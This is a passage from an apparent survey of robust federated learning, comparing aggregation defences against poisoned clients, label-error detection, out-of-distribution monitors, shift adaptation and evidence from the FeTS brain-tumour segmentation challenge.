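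The server has to choose h and send it to every client. Wang and colleagues suggest that a medical network could use h to penalise biomarker values outside the plausible range. They tested the method with logistic regression on artificial data and on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the artificial data, three clients had extreme values in 5% to 10% of their samples and a small shift in the rest, while the test data was clean.

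| Method | Artificial data | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Not tested | 83.1% |
| Agnostic federated learning | 61.5% | 81.7% |
| Wasserstein-robust | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Client mixtures and Wasserstein | 74.5% | 79.5% |
| With the outlier function | 95.4% | 84.6% |

On Adult, ERM beat all three robust methods that lack the outlier function h, so preparing for the worst case was harmful there. The new method beat ERM by 1.5 points, reported without error margins, but it had information that the others lacked. Most people in the data with capital gains above $20,000 have high incomes, and h penalises the exceptions, some of whom may be real people with a low income and a single large gain. A fairer baseline would be ERM trained after removing the samples that h flags, but the experiments don't include it.

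On the artificial data, h grows with the squared distance from an assumed mean of the clean data. Accuracy stayed high even when that mean was wrong by five standard deviations, probably because the injected outliers were much more extreme. But such a function would also penalise a new scanner whose images are far from the mean. The person who designs h can protect that scanner only if they know about it in advance.

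### Defences that compare client updates

Many defences compare the clients' updates instead of examining samples, and remove or reduce any updates that stand out. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards the extremes before averaging. Krum, from 2017, selects the single update closest to its nearest neighbours.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested these defences on simulated engine data in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. The model predicts how many flights an engine has left before failure. Two clients have engines with one type of fault, and the other two have engines with either of two types, so even honest clients have different data. The table shows the root-mean-square error in flight cycles, where lower is better. With four clients, the median and the trimmed mean are identical.

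| Condition | FedAvg | Median or trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| One client with wrong fault labels | 28.70 | 21.71 | 23.81 |
| One client sending harmful updates | 84.03 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| Two clients sending harmful updates | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| One client planting a backdoor | 16.86 | 17.35 | 19.61 |

Krum was the only defence that withstood two hostile clients, but without an attack it raised the error by 12%, to slightly above the 17.92 average for clients that trained alone. Krum discards three of the four updates in every round, so even when one client is hostile, at least two honest clients have no influence. In one of the five runs with a single hostile client, it settled on an honest client whose model fitted badly, and the error reached about 41, compared with close to 19 in the other four runs.

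A backdoor makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern. Under FedAvg, it worked on 94.9% of the engines that were close to failure but barely changed the ordinary error, so a model can look accurate on clean data and still be unsafe. Krum reduced the success rate to 6.4%, and the median to 49.8%. On data with more varied flight conditions, Krum's error without an attack was 23.59, compared with 20.33 for FedAvg, and 16.1% of backdoor attempts succeeded.

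Mitra and colleagues also tried reweighting honest clients. Favouring clients with low loss gave an error of 18.37, and favouring those with a typical number of faults gave 18.24. Both were worse than FedAvg's 17.95 in a single run. Weighting by accuracy on held-out fault labels gave 17.49, which they count as an improvement. But FedAvg averaged 16.59 over five runs in the attack experiments, so all three methods may be worse than FedAvg.

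### When honest clients come from different domains

The engine clients differ in their faults. In *DoBlock*, Tan, Li and colleagues study clients whose images come from different domains, which is closer to the problem of a new scanner. Without an attack, FedAvg reached 82.1% accuracy on digits from four sources and 86.4% on the four image styles of PACS. When the attacker only changed labels, accuracy fell to 76.0% and 74.7%. A complete backdoor attack succeeded almost every time, but accuracy stayed at 82.0% and 85.8%.

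The next table breaks down accuracy on digits during a backdoor attack. FedAvg does worst on the synthetic digits domain. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates, and MMA also compares updates with one another. FLTrust checks updates against a small trusted dataset that the server holds.

| Method | MNIST | USPS | SVHN | Synthetic digits | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
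| FedAvg | 97.8% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 44.6% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 96.5% | 98.8% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 98.6% |
| MMA | 98.4% | 98.4% | 81.7% | 38.3% | 33.4% |
| FLTrust | 8.0% | 24.4% | 6.6% | 8.5% | 100% |
| DoBlock | 98.2% | 97.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 0.7% |

Multi-Krum lowered accuracy on the synthetic digits by 14 points and did almost nothing to stop the attack. It appears to have discarded useful updates from the unusual domain and kept the hostile ones. MMA stopped most of the attacks but also lowered accuracy on the two hardest domains. Some other defences improved accuracy on the synthetic digits, but the attack still succeeded against them more than 98% of the time.

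FLTrust's collapse shows that trusted data is not a reliable safeguard by itself. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that the server's examples resemble only some of the domains, so honest updates from the others appear to point the wrong way.

DoBlock avoids the choice between trusting and excluding a client. Clients share only a small module that adjusts the style of an image, and each keeps its own classifier, so wrong associations between images and labels cannot pass directly from one client to another. However, there is no single global model. A fourth hospital adopting the system would need labelled data to train its own classifier, so DoBlock's high accuracy does not solve the original problem.

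### Sparing honest clients that are only somewhat unusual

A gentler approach is to leave moderately unusual clients alone. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, measures the squared distance e_i between each client's update and the coordinate-wise median. It standardises this distance and multiplies the client's usual aggregation weight by

γ_i = exp(−2 max(0, z_i − 3)), with z_i = (e_i − median of e) / s

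where s is a robust measure of how much the distances vary, with a minimum of half their median. Suppose the median distance is 1 and s is 0.5. A client at 2.5 keeps its full weight, one at 3 keeps 14% of it, and one at 4 keeps 0.2%. If no client crosses the threshold, the method is identical to FedAvg.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients with different class mixes, three of them hostile. The geometric median reduces the influence of distant updates without excluding any.

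| Method | Subtle changes | Reversed updates | Large random updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| Geometric median | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Under the subtle attack, Multi-Krum did 29 points worse than no defence at all, even though it was given the number of attackers. Al-Masri attributes such losses to filters that discard honest differences between clients. FedTether avoided the loss, but the reported results don't show how many honest clients crossed its threshold. The experiments also cover only label skew, and a hospital with a very different scanner could easily be four times as far from the median as a typical client.

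In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) make honest clients look more alike before the server compares them. Each client weights its classes by the ratio used for label shift, but with an agreed class mix in place of the deployment mix, so all honest clients train for roughly the same class mix.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the benefit grew with the number of hostile clients. Under severe skew with six hostile clients, the method's accuracy averaged over training was 70.8%, compared with 54.2% for the best method without class weights. With two, it did slightly worse than the best such method, at 78.0% compared with 79.4%. Here, sample weights help the server tell honest clients from hostile ones. But the method assumes that images of a given class look the same everywhere, so a client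 with a new scanner would still look unusual to the server.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) shows both sides of the dilemma most clearly. Its method, FedLAW, reverses agnostic federated learning by choosing aggregation weights that minimize the weighted loss, with a cap on each weight and a limit on how many clients can have nonzero weight. A client gains weight when its update agrees with the others and loses weight when its loss is high.

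FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under moderate label skew when 40% of 200 clients trained on wrong labels, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. But if the server sets the limit to exclude 80 clients and only 20 are hostile, at least 60 honest clients get no weight. Those with the highest losses and the least typical updates are the most likely to be excluded, and they could include the only client with a rare scanner.

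*Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise criterion for a network without a central server. After a first round of training, each client measures the size of its loss gradient at the resulting estimate. A large gradient means that the client's loss would still fall steeply if the parameters moved away from that estimate, so the client takes smaller steps in a second round of training. Honest clients have gradients close to zero at the true parameters even if their inputs differ, as long as they share the same relation between input and label. Clients with harmful label errors have larger gradients there.

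Under covariate shift, this would distinguish a client with a new scanner from a client with wrong labels, if the model can represent the shared relation and the first estimate is good enough. It would fail in the example with the faint shadows, where the model has only one probability for both scanners, so an honest client with a new scanner produces the same gradient as a client with wrong labels.

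### Telling hard examples from wrong labels

Excluding a whole client is wasteful if most of its labels are right. At the hospital with 40% wrong labels, the other 60% could still help the model. High loss is a poor way to separate the two groups because difficult cases with correct labels can also have high loss.

*A Second Opinion for Every Label* compares each label with a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Each client splits its data in half, and the clients jointly train two models, each on one half from every client. Each model then predicts labels for the data it was not trained on. A model trained on a wrong label may have memorised it, but the other model has learned mostly from other clients, whose errors may differ.

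Disagreement with the outside model is not enough to reject a label, because that model also doubts difficult images. The method therefore estimates how often each client confuses each pair of classes and applies Bayes' rule:

odds that the label is right = odds from the outside model × client factor

The client factor compares how often the client keeps a correct label with how often it gives that label to examples from the plausible alternative classes. Suppose the outside model gives a label a probability of 5%, or odds of 0.053. If the client's errors are scattered over 99 other classes, the factor can be about 148, and the label is 89% likely to be right. If the client often makes this particular mistake, the factor may be only 1.5 and the label only 7% likely to be right, so the same score from the outside model leads to opposite decisions at different clients.

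The experiments used 20 clients with different class mixes and changed 40% of their labels. This table shows how well three ways of judging labels worked at a threshold of 50%.

| Judgement based on | CIFAR-10: wrong accepted | CIFAR-10: correct rejected | CIFAR-100: wrong accepted | CIFAR-100: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained on the label | 26.2% | 14.5% | 25.2% | 19.4% |
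| An outside model | 2.8% | 44.3% | 0.1% | 70.9% |
| An outside model and the client's errors | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.4% | 11.7% |

The outside model was very good at rejecting wrong labels, but on CIFAR-100 it also rejected most of the correct ones. Training with its scores as sample weights gave 61.4% clean accuracy, compared with 62.4% without sample weights and 68.0% with the full method. Removing nearly all the errors was worse than keeping them because it also removed too many useful examples. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.1% without sample weights to 87.8% with the full method.

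The order in which a network learns examples gives another clue, because networks tend to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. By round 250 on CIFAR-100, a model without sample weights had memorised 41.1% of the wrong labels, compared with 5.5% for the full method. When the sample weights were based on both the client's errors and models that had trained on the same labels, test accuracy fell from 66.4% at round 100 to 63.3% at the end. Stopping early can limit this damage, but it may also prevent the model from learning rare cases that take longer.

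Agreement across clients is less useful when people labelling data for different clients make the same mistakes. On human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outside model repeated 13.0% and 12.4% of the wrong labels, compared with 4.9% and 0.6% for artificial errors. The full method still beat the strongest alternative by 4.0 and 2.8 points. On brain scans with artificial label errors, the method raised average recall across classes from 43.1% to 49.3%.

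The method assumes that each class looks similar across clients. If only one hospital has a new scanner, the outside models will have been trained on few similar images and may reject that hospital's correct labels. The estimate of the hospital's error pattern could then make this worse by counting the scanner's effects as labelling mistakes.

Independent labels for a few of the unusual images would give more direct evidence. At the tenth hospital, a second radiologist could re-read some of the shadows labelled as tumours, ideally with biopsy results. If the shadows are tumours, the hospital deserves more weight, and if they are healthy tissue, its labels need correcting. The scans would not have to leave the hospital.

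## Detection after training: flagging and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A hospital that adopts a trained model can't correct the clients' labels or change their weights, but it can decide which of the model's predictions to use. An OOD score may be useful for this even if it didn't help during training, because the hospital only needs it to keep wrong predictions from reaching patients.

### Answering some inputs and referring the rest

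Selective prediction sets a threshold on a score. The system answers inputs that look safe enough and refers the rest to a person. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

selective accuracy = correctly classified accepted inputs / accepted inputs

Suppose the model classifies 700 of 1,000 scans from scanner D correctly. With a certain threshold, it answers 600 of the 1,000 and gets 540 right, so coverage is 60% and selective accuracy is 90%. The model's wrong answers fall from 300 to 60, but radiologists have to read the other 400 scans, including 160 that the model would have classified correctly. If they are right on 95% of those 400, the hospital is right on 920 of the 1,000 overall. Accepting 600 scans at random would give a selective accuracy of about 70%, so selecting them by score adds about 20 points.

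A stricter threshold usually raises selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the inputs the system answers. But a system that answers only ten easy scans may get them all right, so selective accuracy means little without coverage, the share of all inputs that the system answers.

### Competence regions on held-out domains

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested selective prediction on unseen domains. They used 32 tasks from six image collections, held out one domain in each task, and trained nine classifiers per task. They applied nine scores to each of the 288 networks. The threshold on a score is set to accept 95% of familiar validation images, so it requires no data from the new domain. The inputs that the threshold accepts make up the competence region.

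The table shows medians for two of the scores, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and Deep-KNN. Deep-KNN measures how far an input's features are from the nearest training features. "Gain" is selective accuracy minus accuracy on the whole new domain. "Gap" is selective accuracy minus the model's accuracy on familiar data. VLCS contains photographs from four sources, and SVIRO contains artificial images of car interiors.

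| Dataset | Deep-KNN: coverage | Gain | Gap | MSP: coverage | Gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 66% | +11 | 0 | 84% | +7 | −4 |
| OfficeHome | 82% | +8 | −13 | 84% | +8 | −12 |
| VLCS | 87% | +2 | −9 | 93% | +2 | −10 |
| TerraInc | 37% | +32 | −8 | 85% | +4 | −38 |
| DomainNet | 85% | +4 | −6 | 94% | +3 | −8 |
| SVIRO | 28% | +4 | 0 | 60% | +4 | 0 |

Rejecting inputs raised accuracy on every dataset, but on most of them the accepted answers were still less reliable than the model's answers on familiar data. The gain was largest on the wildlife photographs of TerraInc, where the model achieved it by answering barely a third of them. That gain ranged from 12 to 51 points, depending on the network and the camera location.

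Part of the difference between the two scores comes from coverage, because the same rule made Deep-KNN reject many more TerraInc images. Müller and colleagues also compared a feature-based score, ViM, with the largest logit over a range of coverages and found similar trade-offs. ViM had a clearer advantage when they added images of unknown classes to the test domains.

Six of the nine classifiers used methods designed for robustness to new domains, including Group DRO. None of the six was consistently and significantly more accurate than ERM, either inside the competence region or on the new domains as a whole. These tests therefore provide no evidence that reweighting during training makes the accepted answers more accurate.

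A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar data overall can also reject far more than 5% of the data from a rare domain. In the network where scanner C supplies 5% of the images, it could reject every scan from C.

A hospital may prefer to fix the accuracy and let coverage vary. Müller and colleagues used familiar data to estimate how the chance of an error rises with the score, then accepted only inputs whose estimated chance of error was no higher than the model's usual error rate. With ViM scores, this restored accuracy to its level on familiar data in most new domains, but often at low coverage, and in a few domains accuracy fell well short. The method failed more often when it used the largest logit as the score. The relation between score and error can change in a new domain, and the hospital would not notice without labels from that domain.

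### Errors that a perfect detector misses

A monitor is a component that checks a model's predictions while the model is in use. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should reject incorrect predictions, and that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for error because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

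To separate this problem from the weaknesses of real detectors, they simulated a perfect one, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They tested it with two networks on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images belonged to unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were altered or contained changes computed to mislead the model.

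For example, one of their networks classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 80.4% after mild brightening and 55.2% after stronger brightening. The table shows what a perfect detector would do with 10,000 ordinary test images plus the unfamiliar images in each row.

| Unfamiliar images | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 mildly brightened | 1,960 | 630 | 8,040 |
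| 10,000 strongly brightened | 4,480 | 630 | 5,520 |
| 10,000 from unknown classes | 10,000 | 630 | 0 |
| 100 from unknown classes | 100 | 630 | 0 |

The detector's AUROC is 100% in every row. With mild brightening, it rejects four correct answers for every error it catches. When unknown classes are rare, as they may be in a hospital, it misses 86% of all errors, because nearly all of them occur on familiar images.

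Real detectors also make mistakes. In a 2025 critique, Li and colleagues argue that logit-based scores are answers to the wrong question. In their tests on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, these scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual 95% threshold.

Good detection results can also lead engineers to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and got a different ranking for catching errors than for detecting unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features of each class and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but was unremarkable at detecting unfamiliar images. The other five monitors used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which a hospital could not find without labelled test data.

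Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, including samples that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues left those samples out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features fall outside boxes fitted to the training data. They did not change the classifier. It got only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong, but a few outliers can make a box much larger. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of rejections that were real errors stayed at 0.68, although a paired test found a slight decline. The gain is small but consistent across the 54 cases, and they tested it on only this monitor. Federated clients could apply the same filter locally, since they have the labels, but wrong labels would make it discard some good examples.

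### Shifted inputs that the model gets right

Detectors often react to harmless changes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised the ostrich, but the image's rank among images of unknown classes dropped by 38.4% under the detector ViM and by 39.6% under the detector ReAct.

They also tested this on a larger scale, comparing 31,807 photographs from 637 classes the classifier had not been trained on with drawings, sculptures and other renditions of classes it had. The photographs were chosen to resemble the training images in style. At the same visual distance from the training images, recent detectors reacted more strongly to the new styles than to the new classes. A hospital needs a detector that does the opposite, accepting a darker image of a tumour and flagging tuberculosis.

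Training a model to detect outliers can make the conflict worse. In outlier exposure, the model also trains on outlier images and learns to give every class the same probability for them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most tests with unknown classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of known classes. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proves that the two aims conflict for detectors based on the MSP. If the model responds similarly to altered images of known classes and to images of unknown classes, teaching it to be uncertain about the unknown classes also makes it uncertain about the altered images.

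This may be why FedATOL, which trains on artificial outliers, lost 12 points of accuracy under severe label skew. The conflict does not affect every detector. Fitting FOOGD's score model to a frozen classifier improved detection without changing any predictions, although the threshold can still reject correct answers.

Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide whether they want a model to generalise to a shift or detect it. For scans from a new hospital, engineers would usually prefer generalisation. However, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that covariate shift ranges from mild corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible. If a scan is so dark that nobody could see a tumour in it, the system should reject it, even if the model was trained to recognise the patient's condition.

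### Unknown inputs with a familiar background

The opposite failure occurs when a model relies on a misleading clue that an unknown input also contains. Ming, Yin and Li studied this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), using Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the type of bird in training, then tested the energy score on landscapes without birds and on unrelated images such as house numbers. The table shows the share of each that passed at the 95% threshold.

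| Background matches bird in training | Landscapes accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 43.9% |

The classifier labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, so it was responding to the background. The results varied over four runs, with standard deviations of about 12 points for the landscapes, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But landscapes were much harder to detect than house numbers at every level.

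A score based on distances between features rejected unrelated images well, which is the easier problem, but did poorly on landscapes. With a 70% match, it accepted 0.8% of unrelated images, compared with 47.5% for the MSP. For landscapes, Ming and colleagues found that it lowered the rate only from 74.7% to 69.4%.

The same could happen in a hospital network. If most of the training scans from scanner A show tumours, the model may learn to associate that scanner's image texture with tumours. It could then confidently misdiagnose an unfamiliar disease in a scan from the same machine, and the detector would accept the scan.

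### Judging a detector by the model's own errors

One response to these problems is to change what counts as a correct rejection. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that a detector should reject an input exactly when the deployed model would misclassify it. The detector should then accept a darker scan that the model classifies correctly and reject a familiar scan that the model gets wrong. The correct decision for the same scan can therefore differ between models.

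ImageNet-R contains the renditions used in the ostrich study, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. In the table, "Accepted" is the share of images that the MSP accepts when it also accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Model | ImageNet-R: accuracy | Accepted | ImageNet-A: accuracy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% | 0.0% | 81.5% |
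| CLIP, small | 60.6% | 92.3% | 22.8% | 89.5% |
| CLIP, large | 87.7% | 96.1% | 70.7% | 91.2% |

The large CLIP model looks worst on ImageNet-R when judged as a detector of shift, because it accepts nearly all the images. But it classifies most of them correctly, so it is right to accept those if the aim is to catch errors. Judging detection by errors does not improve the scores used to accept or reject images, though. ResNet-50 misclassified every ImageNet-A photograph, and the MSP still accepted four fifths of them.

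Averly and Chao found that the MSP was generally the best of five scores at separating correct from wrong predictions on familiar and shifted images, but no single score was best for unknown classes. They also found that models with higher accuracy on shifted images had higher F1 scores for picking out the correct predictions, and concluded that better generalisation makes errors easier to detect.

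The F1 result is weaker than it looks, because F1 rises with the model's accuracy even when the detector accepts every image. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the model's accuracy a, so its F1 score is 2a / (1 + a). On ImageNet-R, that is 0.53 for ResNet-50 and 0.93 for the large CLIP model. A comparison at equal coverage would show whether the errors are easier to find.

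Other researchers have adopted the error-based view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study how to choose thresholds, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to aircraft that use cameras to land. *TrustLoRA* (2025) similarly aims to reject both unknown classes and misclassified images of known ones, and reports that covariate shift makes this much harder.

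Measuring errors requires labels. If radiologists at the fourth hospital read only the scans the monitor sends them, they will never find the model's errors on accepted scans. They would also have to check a random sample of those scans.

### Fed-ADE: adjusting the learning rate to the shift

Rejection leaves the model as it is, so a hospital that permanently switches to an unfamiliar scanner may go on referring most of its scans. Some federated methods instead update the model when a client's data changes. Park, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-ADE*, do this without new labels. For every new batch of inputs, a client averages the model's predicted class probabilities, q, and its features, z, and compares both with the previous batch:

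S = ½ [1 − cos(q_old, q_new)] + ¼ [1 − cos(z_old, z_new)]

The cosine is 1 when two averages point in the same direction, so S is 0 if nothing has changed. The client then sets its learning rate between a minimum and a maximum:

learning rate = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × S

In the image experiments, the learning rate's limits were 0.000005 and 0.0001. If the average prediction for two classes moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) and the features stay the same, S is 0.11 and the learning rate rises to about 0.000015, three times its minimum.

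As in the label-shift methods, the client estimates its new class mix from its predictions and a table of the classifier's typical errors, which the server provides. It then trains on its original labelled data, reweighting the losses to match that mix. The clients share some layers of the updated model and keep the rest local.

The table shows average accuracy for 100 clients whose data changes steadily over 100 steps. Fed-POE is another federated adaptation method, and the fixed-rate versions are Fed-ADE without the shift signal.

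| Method | CIFAR-10, changing class mix | CIFAR-10, growing corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fed-POE | 71.3% | 44.5% |
| Low fixed rate | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Medium fixed rate | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| High fixed rate | 63.8% | 40.6% |
| Fed-ADE | 73.8% | 64.4% |

The shift signal added 3.0 points over the medium fixed rate when the class mix changed, but only 0.5 when the images became corrupted. This may be because, in the formulas, new images affect the training loss only through the estimated class mix, so the model does not learn directly from their changed appearance. The signal's main benefit may be protection against a badly chosen fixed rate, since the high rate lost more than 20 points under corruption. The main comparison leaves out the original, unadapted model, so it doesn't show how much adapting helped.

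Park and colleagues require each client to have a stream of unlabelled inputs, its original labelled data, the server's error table and enough computing power to keep training.

### ShiftEx: a separate model for each kind of data

*Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) describes ShiftEx, which keeps several global models, called experts. ShiftEx divides time into windows and goes through four steps in each.

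1. Each client compares the features and class proportions of its current data with those of the previous window.
2. It sends the server its features in summary form, its class proportions and the two measured differences.
3. The server groups clients whose features have changed in similar ways and looks for an expert that has trained on similar features.
4. If it finds one, the group continues training that expert. Otherwise the group trains a new one, unless it is too small, in which case its members adapt a model locally.

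In the experiments, half the clients received a different kind of data in each window. The table shows each method's highest accuracy in the last window and how many rounds it took to regain 95% of its pre-shift accuracy. FedProx trains a single model, while FedDrift keeps several and groups clients by their losses.

| Method | Satellite images: accuracy | Rounds | Corrupted photographs: accuracy | Rounds |
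|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | 37.0% | Over 51 | 36.3% | Over 40 |
| FedDrift | 54.1% | Over 51 | 51.4% | Over 40 |
| ShiftEx | 66.1% | 4 | 59.9% | 30 |

More than half of ShiftEx's lead over FedProx may come from having several models, since FedDrift also has several and gets most of the same lead. Bhope and colleagues write that ShiftEx beat every other method by 15 to 30 points on the satellite images, but in their results its lead over FedDrift grows from 2.4 points in the first test window to 12.0 in the last.

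Although ShiftEx recovered faster, its accuracy still fell by 34.9 points after the first shift in the corrupted photographs, compared with 27.2 for FedProx. It took 29 rounds to recover. A hospital could use selective prediction to refer more scans during that time, although the experiments do not test this combination.

ShiftEx requires more of its clients than Fed-ADE does, because they need new labelled data in every window and must report their features and class proportions honestly. Class proportions can reveal how common a disease is at a hospital, and features may reveal information about individual patients. Bhope and colleagues propose processing both in a protected area of the server's hardware. They also list as a limitation that the number of experts may grow.

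Both methods measure how much a client's data changes over time, not how unfamiliar it is. If the fourth hospital has used scanner D since it joined, its data looks stable from one batch to the next. Fed-ADE would keep the learning rate near the minimum, and the published ShiftEx algorithm sets both differences to zero for a client with no earlier window. ShiftEx could catch this case by comparing a new client's features with those of its existing experts, as it already does for clients whose data has changed.

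## Evidence from real hospital networks

Most of the experiments so far used simulated clients, made by dividing public image collections. Real hospitals differ in scanners, patients and labelling habits all at once. The largest body of evidence on them concerns brain tumours. The model's task is segmentation, which means marking the part of an MRI scan that the tumour occupies. The usual measure is the Dice score:

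Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the predicted region + size of the true region)

If the model marks 100 units of tissue, the radiologist marks 80, and 72 units are in both sets, the Dice score is (2 × 72) / (100 + 80) = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1.

### The FeTS challenge

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge is a public competition that began in 2021. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes its first two rounds. The 2022 round had two tasks.

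In the first task, entrants designed the aggregation rule and chose which hospitals trained in each round. They could also adjust the learning rate and the number of local passes, but not the neural network. The organisers simulated the federation on one machine, using 1,251 public scans divided by hospital of origin into 23 clients. Each entry had one week of simulated time, based on delays measured in a real federation. The organisers ranked the entries on 570 hidden scans, and a third of the ranking depended on how quickly the model improved.

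The second task sent finished models to 32 hospitals on six continents, including 24 that had supplied no training data. These models had trained on pooled scans, so this task did not test weighting. The challenge did test weighting separately, but without singling out new hospitals, so it did not measure how weighting affects performance at new hospitals specifically.

### How the winners weighted hospitals

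*FedCostWAvg* (2021) describes the rule that won the first round. As Rawat, Zizzo and colleagues restate it in *Robust Learning Protocol for Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge* (2022), it combines a client's share of the data with its share of recent progress. With both parts counting equally, the aggregation weight is

a_k = ½ (n_k / n) + ½ (r_k / Σ_j r_j)

where r_k is the client's previous validation loss divided by its current one. Take the three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images. If the loss falls by a fifth at the two larger ones and by a third at the smallest, the ratios are 1.25, 1.25 and 1.5, and the smallest hospital's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.24. With equal progress everywhere it would still rise to 0.22. In this example, most of the change comes from no longer favouring large hospitals, and little comes from the signal.

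The winning team in 2022, FLSTAR, multiplied each client's data size by its validation loss. Like agnostic federated learning, this favours clients that the model fits badly. But FLSTAR trained on only the six largest clients, so a small hospital with a rare scanner would have had no influence. The teams in second and third place gave more weight to clients whose parameters were close to the average, which favours typical hospitals. Their mean ranks were 3.05 and 3.35, compared with 2.75 for FLSTAR. The teams also differed in learning rates and client selection, so the ranking doesn't show whether unusual hospitals should get more or less weight.

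*The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (Linardos, Pati and colleagues, 2025) reports the third round of the challenge, which had only the simulated aggregation task. FedPOD won with a Dice score of 0.75 averaged over three tumour regions, and the last of the six entries scored 0.64. FedPOD's lead came from its speed, and a related entry, FedPID, ranked first on segmentation quality alone. FedPOD builds on FedPIDAvg, a 2022 entry that weights each client by a sum of its data size, its latest fall in loss and its losses over the last five rounds. FedPIDAvg also leaves out some "outliers", meaning hospitals with unusually many scans rather than unusual images, and FedPOD brings them back.

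### The margin over plain averaging

Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 ranking includes FedAvg, so the official results don't show how the entries compare with it. The entrants' own comparisons had conflicting results. *FedCostWAvg* reports a clear improvement. Rawat and colleagues tried five other weightings. The best Dice scores for these ranged from 0.757 to 0.785, compared with 0.777 for FedAvg. They ran each only once and describe the benefits as marginal.

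The most careful comparison from outside the competition is *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien, 2024), which used the same 23 hospitals and tested on new patients from those hospitals in five-fold cross-validation. SCAFFOLD corrects client drift without favouring unusual clients, and q-FedAvg gives more weight to clients with high loss.

| Training | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
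| Pooled data | 0.903 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.897 |
| FedAvg | 0.891 |
| FedPIDAvg | 0.891 |
| FedAvg with equal client weights | 0.871 |
| One large hospital alone | 0.871 |
| q-FedAvg | 0.803 |

FedPIDAvg's weights did not improve average performance across hospitals, but FedPIDAvg did better than FedAvg at four hospitals with atypical scans. Manthe and colleagues explain that large hospitals improve quickly and dominate the early rounds, and that the weight then moves to hospitals that are still improving. SCAFFOLD helped the same four hospitals and closed half of the gap between FedAvg and pooled training.

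q-FedAvg, which favours hospitals with high loss, made the scores more even across hospitals but lowered them almost everywhere. It was the only method trained without a falling learning rate, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. Equal weighting also did worse than FedAvg here, although it had helped on PACS. It gives hospitals with as few as four patients as much influence as those with hundreds. Manthe and colleagues attribute its lower score to slower convergence.

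Training time may explain part of the disagreement. Rawat and colleagues could fit about 16 rounds with all clients into the simulated week, whereas Manthe and colleagues trained FedAvg for 300 rounds. A rule can win the challenge by improving the model faster, even if FedAvg would catch up later.

### The spread across unseen hospitals

In the second task, Zenk and colleagues evaluated 41 models on 2,625 patients. The best model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most hospitals, compared with a typical score of about 0.83 for agreement between two radiologists. Scores were clearly lower at several hospitals, and segmentation failed badly on some scans, both at hospitals that had supplied training data and at those that had not. The leading models' scores varied far more between hospitals than between models at the same hospital.

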